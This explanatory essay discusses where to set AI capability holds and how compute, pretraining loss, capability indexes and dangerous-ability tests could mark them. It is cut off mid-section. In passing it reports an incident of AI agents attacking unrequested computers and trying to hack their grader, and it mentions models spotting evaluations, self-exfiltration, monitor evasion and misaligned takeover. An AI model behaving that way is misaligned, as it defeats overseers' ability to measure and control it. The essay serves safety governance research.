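# Uncertainty about where AI becomes dangerous, and how far below that point to hold

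## What a capability hold is and why it needs a stopping point

A capability hold is a deliberate stop to making AI systems more capable. During a hold, developers still run and study the models they have, and they work on security, monitoring, and alignment, which is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. A hold differs from a permanent ban because the people who propose holds mostly expect to lift them one day. It also differs from "pacing", which the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* explains as intentionally slowing development down. A developer who holds has to choose a stopping point rather than a speed, and that point has to lie below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, though nobody knows where that level is.

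In 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories took up the subject in public. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which otherwise opposes letting the industry police itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI had already interrupted some of its training for two weeks that July. In November Pachocki proposed an industry limit based partly on how well a model predicts text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits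 on AI Development* (2026). A week later Altman asked for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. He added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Such a ceiling is close to a hold. Amodei has not gone so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he asks for legal speed limits but still calls pausing infeasible and undesirable.

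### Four points on one line

Suppose a single number could express how capable an AI system is. Four things would then lie on the same scale, and people often confuse them.

The *danger point* is the level of capability at which a given catastrophic harm becomes possible under given safeguards. It is an unknown fact about the world. A *capability threshold* is a line written into a company policy, a law or an agreement to stand in for the danger point. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological or nuclear weapons. The *hold point* is the measured level at which developers actually stop. The *safety margin* is the distance between the hold point and the best estimate of the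 danger point.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best estimate of the danger point is 160, a company's policy sets its threshold at 150, and the company stops at 140, leaving a safety margin of 20. If the true danger point is 170, the company has more room than it thinks. If it is 135, the company has already passed it, though its documents still show a margin of 20. The margin is measured from an estimate, so it protects people only to the extent that the estimate is good.

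The danger point also moves. A model that is skilled at breaking into computers can do less harm inside a sealed network than on the open internet, so it may be below the danger point until it is given internet access. During a successful hold, safety work raises the danger point, which eventually leaves room to raise the hold point too.

Treating capability as a single line is a simplification, though it is good enough to show what a margin is. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns against a one-dimensional notion of capability. Narrow systems, or systems that act less on their own, might deliver many of the benefits without the same risk of losing control. A hold could therefore stop progress in some directions and allow it in others.

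### What moves a system along the line

Developers can raise capability in at least four ways, and each works separately from the others.

During *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns language, facts and a good deal of general skill by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. *Post-training* follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for successful outputs, such as a program that passes its tests. *Scaffolding* is the software around the finished model, such as tools, a memory, helper models and a loop that lets it try again after a failure. *Computing used at run time* also matters, because the same model will often solve a harder problem if its user pays for it to reason longer or make many attempts.

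The later steps can have large effects. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of the top score on this index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. The safety organisation Apollo Research thought the gains from scaffolds, tools and prompts were large enough that its *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for the same benchmarks, one for agents that developers have barely tuned and one for agents they have tuned heavily.

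This affects what counts as stopping. A rule against new pretraining runs still allows post-training. A rule against all training still allows scaffolding and run-time computing, which a hold can't easily forbid because studying a model involves running it, often with tools.

### Why a developer might want to stop close to danger

If AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability, a developer that doesn't have to race anyone could follow the obvious advice and stay far below that level. Such a developer might not want to, for two decent reasons.

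One reason is that a more capable model does more alignment research per month. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, treats this research as an especially important use of AI labour, and in his essay on restraint he calls human alignment researchers too scarce and slow. The other reason is that researchers learn most from systems that resemble the ones they are worried about. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. He compares trying to address the alignment risks of that time's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

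*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft notes on what a responsible leading company should do, gives both reasons. By default, the company keeps going until its models have enough general ability to take over AI research and safety work, then pauses. It gets more safety work out of each month if it slows down later. The plan assumes that the risk before that level is low compared with the risk beyond it.

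In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest argument for moving fast and pausing late. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. He assumes that if superintelligence went well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once with a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

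That compares launching now with never launching. Waiting is a third option, and Bostrom gives a formula for how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if launch happened today, and suppose that safety work shrinks this risk continuously at rate *r*. The best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

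or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Take a starting risk of 20%. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of 3.2 years. If it removes 90% a year, the wait falls to about 15 months, because the job is soon done. If it removes only 1% a year, the answer is to launch immediately, since waiting buys almost nothing.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. He argues that researchers have to work on precursors until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. After that, they can probe the real system and use it as a research assistant. He expects this to bring a "safety windfall", with very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, then diminishing returns. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best plan in this version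 is often to pause for months or a small number of years after AGI arrives and before full deployment. In some scenarios, it is even better to speed up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

I think this applies to a capability hold less than the slogan suggests, because of the assumptions behind it.

These models assume that any catastrophe happens at launch. Researchers can therefore keep a finished AGI in a constrained environment for a year without adding any AI risk, except in a variant where the world's general death rate rises in the meantime. For a hold, this is the most important assumption, because some danger points may come earlier, in training or internal use. One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down is an incident of this kind, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating their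 performance.

An annual death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but far fewer people than that die in a given year, because the world's population is fairly young. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, or about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, which matches Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the wait from 3.2 years to 8.6 years and lowers the risk remaining at launch from about 10% to about 3%.

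Carlsmith replies to Bostrom that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts threats to civilisation or individual deaths. He thinks this is easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades. He also gives large weight to future generations, which Bostrom's paper leaves out. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, more bluntly classes the paper as accelerationist, which seems a little unfair. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In what appears to be his reply in the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the version on the forum LessWrong, he also says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance.

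### Why a developer might want to stop well short

The roadmap's advice to stop late assumes that the company leads its competitors by only 1 to 12 months. The roadmap acknowledges that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan. A company that can pause for only six months should do so when each month would improve safety the most. If it had ten years, it could have reason to pause earlier, and the roadmap lists a large lead as one such reason.

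Some proposals aim for roughly ten years. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much time they leave for safety work, from about 10 years under strong international cooperation down to 2 to 9 months for a leading company on its own. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A project with that much time can stop at a low capability level, work for a year, go up a step and stop again. It loses little if the first stop was lower than necessary.

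The roadmap gives another reason for stopping early. Developers rely on control techniques, which are ways of keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. These techniques may fail before the models reach the planned stopping level, which would make the last capability gains before that level the dangerous ones.

Others would stop at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares several courses governments might take and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except building an "off switch" and halting. Häggström, quoting himself in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), pictures a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. The driver should stop the car, because slowing from 90 km/h to 50 doesn't help much if the edge could be anywhere.

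The fog analogy is a fair picture of not knowing the danger point, but it leaves out whether a developer learns anything while stopped. By Amodei's bacteria comparison, a developer that stopped in 2023 might have learned little. But Amodei also says that today's models are an almost endless source of insight into how alignment goes right and wrong, and that even an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the argument for building more capable models in order to have something worth studying is weaker than it was. The argument from labour still holds, because a better model is still a better research assistant.

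### Stopping too early and stopping too late

If a developer stops too early, safety research slows, patients wait longer for treatments, and companies lose revenue, but the developer can still train the next model later. Stopping too late may be a mistake the developer can't correct. If a model has already helped someone release a pathogen, or has copied itself to computers its makers don't control, lowering the hold point won't undo the damage.

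The best estimate of the danger point is a bad place to stop. If the true value is as likely to lie below the estimate as above it, a developer who stops there has an even chance of already being past the danger point. Leaving a margin below the estimate reduces that chance but sacrifices some usefulness.

Early stops may not always be correctable, though. Bostrom lists many ways a pause can backfire, and several are hard to reverse. People may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one they need. Work may move to less scrupulous developers. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that capability jumps when it ends. A short moratorium may become permanent. Carlsmith adds that other threats, such as engineered pandemics, continue during a pause, and he warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before lifting restraint.

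He would rather have restraint in stages than one big pause, with standards that developers must meet before each new level and a realistic way of meeting them. Such a scheme would make it easy to correct a stop that came too early, which is otherwise hard. Even with these complications, the asymmetry looks sound to me for harms on the scale of extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

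How large the margin should be depends on how uncertain the danger point is, for several reasons. Benchmarks can be unreliable. Scores on MMLU, once a standard test of knowledge, stalled around 90%, partly because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Test results can also understate what a model could do with better prompts, tools or further training. A model may have latent capabilities that no method known at the time of testing can bring out, so it can become more dangerous during a hold without any new training if someone finds such a method. The next model may be much more capable than its developers expected and pass the danger point in one step. Different harms become possible at different capability levels, so there are several danger points. People who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen will also put the danger point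 in different places, even when they agree on every test result.

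## Which measurement could mark the hold point

No one can measure the danger point directly, so a developer who wants to hold below it has to measure something else and stop when that reaches an agreed figure. The four serious candidates are training compute, pretraining loss, a capability index, and tests of specific dangerous abilities. A developer can work out compute and loss before a model is finished, but neither is obviously connected to harm. Tests of dangerous abilities are closely connected to harm, but no one can run them until the model has been built.

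### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate it from its own records by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. For ordinary language models, a shortcut is to count about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

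Training compute has some advantages as a hold point. The developer knows the figure before the run starts, so it can stop before building anything dangerous. A rule can also count post-training as well as pretraining. But outsiders without access to the developer's records know the figure much less precisely. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a range from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, more than a factor of five.

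The larger problem is that a fixed cap on computing allows more capable AI as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods let developers get about six times as much out of the same computing each year. Suppose governments cap every training run at 10²⁶ operations, having judged that today's methods can't make anything dangerous with that much. At that rate, a developer who obeys the cap could build after one year what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ operations at the start, and after two years what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷. To hold capability still, the governments would have to lower the cap by about 14% every month, relying on an estimate of the rate that may be out of date.

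In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. So a cap at 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted most of that year's Claude models.

A developer can legally get round a compute cap by using better algorithms. It could also cheat by splitting the work over several runs, or by having a large existing model write the training data for a smaller one. Still, Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), calls compute caps his favourite way to slow AI down. He wants to restrain AI research as a whole, and he thinks limits on how capable a model may be are a bad way to do it.

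### How pretraining loss works

Loss avoids part of the drift that affects compute, because loss falls both when a developer uses more compute and when the developer uses compute better. For this reason, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, called loss much better than compute alone in a personal post. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the post.

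Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text that the model never saw in training, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For a text of *N* tokens,

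*L* = −(1/*N*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ],

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. *L* is the loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is

perplexity = *e*ᴸ, so *L* = ln(perplexity).

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of zero.

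Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has a theory of why this number matters. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He treats a predictor and a compressor as the same thing. If a model gives a token a probability of one half, a program can store that token in one bit. At a probability of one in eight, it needs three bits. A better predictor can therefore compress text into a smaller file, and Pachocki thinks progress on this task is the main way that surprising new abilities emerge.

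Loss is also easy to forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase. Loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as training compute grows, so a developer can fit the curve to small models and extend it to larger ones. The developer could then tell that a planned run would cross the hold point and cancel it.

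### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) reports that they cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of held-out code, and that loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. The two middle columns of the table below convert his figures using the formula above. The percentage is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right token.

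| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Chance given to the right token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | usable step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.23 | above 45% | large gains in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | unknown |

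Everything between the first ChatGPT and the mathematical breakthroughs happened while that chance rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the window from 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today.

He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, before moving to the next limit. This is a capability hold, though he doesn't call it one, and he doesn't say what the first limit should be.

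Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. Each laboratory measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's 0.76 isn't comparable to a figure from Google. Loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do. It also doesn't reflect what a developer adds after pretraining, including the long reasoning that made a large difference to recent models. Finally, nobody knows how low loss can go.

The last problem is that the floor is unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable even in principle. For example, a programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason. Loss can't fall below the amount this randomness contributes. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.30. A model at 0.76 then has 0.46 of avoidable error, and an improvement to 0.70 removes 13% of it. If the floor is 0.65, the same improvement removes 55%. These floors are invented, but they show why a safety margin of 0.06 could be modest or enormous.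 Near the floor, small steps in loss might correspond to large steps in ability.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. The Japanese news site oaoage gives his three complaints in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the loss by altering how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to increase a model's abilities.

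His evidence for the first complaint pairs OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores, with their uncertainty ranges.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
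| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points on Anthropic's index and by about 18 on the public one. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the gap represents well over a year of progress at the frontier. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

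The same thing happened at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase also finds little difference in OpenAI's data between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

The two indexes aren't independent, since Anthropic's includes much of Epoch's public data. But the ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap, so the order of those two seems reliable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to put a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. A hold needs an upper bound, because the people relying on it want to know that a model below the line can't do more than a certain amount.

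Pachocki could fairly answer that he asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". A loss limit might also slow post-training indirectly, if further gains there depend on better pretrained models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) are unsure whether it would. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then most likely build smarter successors despite the limit.

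### Comparing loss between companies, and gaming it

Manheim objects that loss is averaged per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. According to Manheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so each token is easier to guess and Anthropic's models get a lower loss. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 100 (the sum in the formula, before averaging). If one company splits the passage into 110 tokens and the other into 132, their models' losses are 0.91 and 0.76. That difference comes entirely from how the text was split, yet it is as large as the distance on Pachocki's scale from GPT-4 to the mathematical breakthroughs.

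Testers can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters in the passage, which is the same for everyone. OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that an adjustment wouldn't be hard and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal. Part of Manheim's complaint is that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why a rule has to change before it is fair to them. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own series, because the company changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and the published curve may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to a small amount of test data.

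A loss limit would also give developers a reason to deliberately make their models look worse on a test than they are, the reverse of the usual incentive, and this is easy to do. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a less obvious version might work better. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a probability of one in a million to some harmless token that makes up 1% of the test text. Each occurrence then adds 13.8 to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.14. A model whose true loss is 0.70 would measure about 0.84 and be almost as useful as before.

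Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch much of this by reading the training code and data and giving the model extra training to reveal what the company had hidden. They are less sure that anyone could always say what counts as cheating. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at once for legitimate reasons, but its loss figures would still stop being comparable. Manheim considers loss harder to game than most plausible alternatives, except through outright sabotage of this kind.

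Even without cheating, the model with lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, as an analysis in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. In an invented example, two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a 51% chance every time, so it always picks correctly, and its loss is 0.67. The second gives the right answer a 99% chance on nine questions out of ten and 5% on the tenth. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its loss is only 0.31, because its high confidence on the other nine lowers its average loss by more than the mistake raises it.

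Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit. They analyse a simple version, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and judge it good but less good than other ways of slowing down. They would want a reasonable third party to run it, and they think such a body could fairly easily make a shared test set. They also want measures to stop unused improvements in training methods from building up. They defend an incomplete rule on the grounds that companies can amend it once it exists. This seems right as long as everyone treats the loss limit as only part of a hold.

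### A capability index

An index scores the finished model, so it registers the gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges its benchmarks by item response theory, as the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a standard form of the theory, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

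score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%. With *a* equal to 1, a model one unit above it gets 73% and a model two units above gets 88%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores together.

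A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark. If an old model and a middling one share an easy test, and the middling one shares a hard test with a new model, the method can put the old and new models on the same scale. This matters because benchmarks become less useful as models improve. According to Understanding AI, companies no longer report their MMLU scores. An index can replace a test like MMLU with a harder one without starting again.

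However, the units are a convention. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A step from 150 to 160 could add more or less danger than a step from 140 to 150. Anthropic's version uses a separate scale. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and *Epoch AI*, another entry in the same notes, warns against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with the public ones. A rule to stop at 155 would therefore have to name the index.

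Measurement error uses up part of a safety margin. In the public data, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is nearly seven points wide, or about half a year of progress at the recent rate, and more of it lies above the estimate than below. The same is true of GPT-5.2, which scores 152.0 with a range from 149.0 to 157.0. A developer that wanted to be fairly sure of staying under a line would have to compare that line with the top of the range.

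A company can game an index by choosing which benchmarks go in, or by putting less effort into testing a model that is close to the hold point. Even an honest tester has to make choices that change the result. KIberblick reports that on SWE-CoWork, a coding benchmark, the best agents passed about 65% of the individual checks but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks. Their score therefore depends heavily on whether the tester gives partial credit.

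Like an average, an index can hide differences that matter for judging danger. Two models can both score 150 even if one is far better at breaking into computers. If a model improved sharply at one dangerous skill, an index based on hundreds of tests would barely change.

### Tests of specific dangerous abilities

Testers can also measure the harm itself, or a safe imitation of it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a threat simulation for biological weapons, in which novices try to carry out a mock version of the main steps, some of them with access to a model and some without. The result is the difference in success rates:

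uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it).

Uplift bears directly on the question people care about, but measurements of it tend to be noisy. Suppose 2 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 40 succeed with it. That is a large uplift, 15 percentage points, but a gap at least that big in either direction would occur about 9% of the time even if the model made no difference. More volunteers would settle the matter, but recruiting them would take time and money, and the next model would already be in training.

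Some dangers aren't suited to experiments. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to establish how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. Although METR had unusually good access, much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A hold point that rival companies and governments have to check can't easily be based on such evidence.

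A developer can game these tests by giving the volunteers poor instructions or too little time. The model may be able to game them too, because Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is evaluating them. Tests of specific abilities also cover only the harms that somebody thought of in advance, so they are poorly suited to abilities that Pachocki says he can't name.

Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after post-training, direct tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research, according to Faisal. Auditors working inside the laboratories would check the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that monitoring and AI's share of the development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. A rule that made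 a developer stop when any one of several measures crossed its threshold would be much harder to game, because the developer would have to manipulate all of them at once, but it would also cause more mistaken stops.

### A precise number and an unknown danger

Adding measures doesn't show where to draw the lines. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with thousands of times less compute, but loss measures how well a model predicts text. When Pachocki's chart appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis. OpenAI's experience supports this. By Pachocki's account, solutions to long-open mathematical problems turned up one after another in a single Slack thread soon after the company moved to a model at about 0.76. People noticed the link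 between that number and the ability to solve such problems afterwards.

The same goes for 10²⁶ operations or an index score of 155. Even if someone set a limit at a loss of 0.72 and every laboratory measured its models to two decimal places, the size of the safety margin would still depend on whether the first dangerous ability appears at 0.70 or 0.74.

Larsen and colleagues aren't much troubled by this, because they think alignment and security are so poor that companies should slow down now, whatever the chart shows. This leads to a limit at roughly the level of the best existing models. Such a limit is also easier to base on measurement, because people have worked with models at 0.76 and know some of what they can do, whereas they would have to extrapolate to any lower figure. But that knowledge covers only the post-training those models have had so far, and a limit set in 2024 at GPT-4o's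 loss would have permitted o3.

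## Why test results understate what a model can do

When tests of dangerous abilities are wrong, they usually understate what a model can do. A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do it, but a failure shows only that the model failed with those instructions, those tools and that amount of compute. Someone else might get it to succeed next week. A test score, like pretraining loss, is therefore only a lower bound on ability, while deciding where to hold requires an upper bound.

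Elicitation is the effort of drawing out a model's best performance. Let *S*(*e*) be a model's score under elicitation method *e*, and let *e*\* be the best method available at the time. The *elicitation gap* is

gap = *S*(*e*\*) − *S*(the method the tester used).

Nobody knows *e*\*. Testers can only estimate the gap by trying harder and seeing how far the score rises, so their estimates tend to be too low as well. Methods invented after the test can raise the score further, but that increase doesn't count towards this gap.

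### How a test loses ability, step by step

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff connect the model to a scaffold, adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then run the model six times on each task in a larger group. Afterwards they check for cheating and for runs that didn't have enough compute. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and any step can make the result understate the model's real ability.

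A test can't measure a skill that none of its tasks require. Some tasks are also faulty, and METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure broke or a task needed fixing. If nobody notices a fault, it looks like the model failed.

METR (2024) concluded that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily make performance worse by accident, after two open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than its own very simple agent on the same model. Refusals can also lower scores. A model that declines every question about pathogens will score low on biology however capable it is, so the Frontier Model Forum lists checking for refusals among good testing practices.

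Tools and scaffolding can matter even more. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison that changed only the software around a model. Pass rates on 89 command-line tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%.

A test that allows only one attempt can also understate what a model can do over many. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in 20 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Repeated submissions raised scores by 9 percentage points when the models didn't learn whether they were right, and by 25 points when they did. Someone trying to break into a computer usually gets that feedback,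 because the break-in either works or doesn't.

Testers also limit how much computing a model can use, usually by capping the tokens it may read and write. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which often matter most for danger. One of AISI's tests, *The Last Ones*, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

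Finally, the result depends on how the run is scored. Under a pass-or-fail rule, a model that completes 31 of the 32 steps gets the same zero as a model that completes none. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was right. When they counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The more generous rule is suitable only when the user can recognise a correct answer.

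These losses can compound quickly. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) point out in *Frontier Lag* that if nine separate choices each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, it keeps 0.9⁹, or 39%, of that performance. They acknowledge that treating the losses as independent is a simplification, since a good choice at one step can make up for a bad one at another.

They also audited the academic literature and found that researchers often test old models. In the median paper, the tested model was about 10 points behind the best available one on Epoch AI's index, or roughly nine months of recent progress. The gap was only 3.5 points in papers that gave their test dates, so guessed dates may account for part of the larger figure. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. A government that set a hold point from published papers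 would be relying on results that were already out of date when published.

### Early measurements of the gap

The obvious way to measure the gap is to test the same model twice, once with weak elicitation and once with strong. The results are hard to compare, though, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggested converting every improvement into training compute:

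1. Train a model with compute *C* and record its score.
2. Apply the improvement, such as a new tool, and record the higher score.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that would have produced the higher score without the improvement.
4. The *compute-equivalent gain* is *C*′/*C*.

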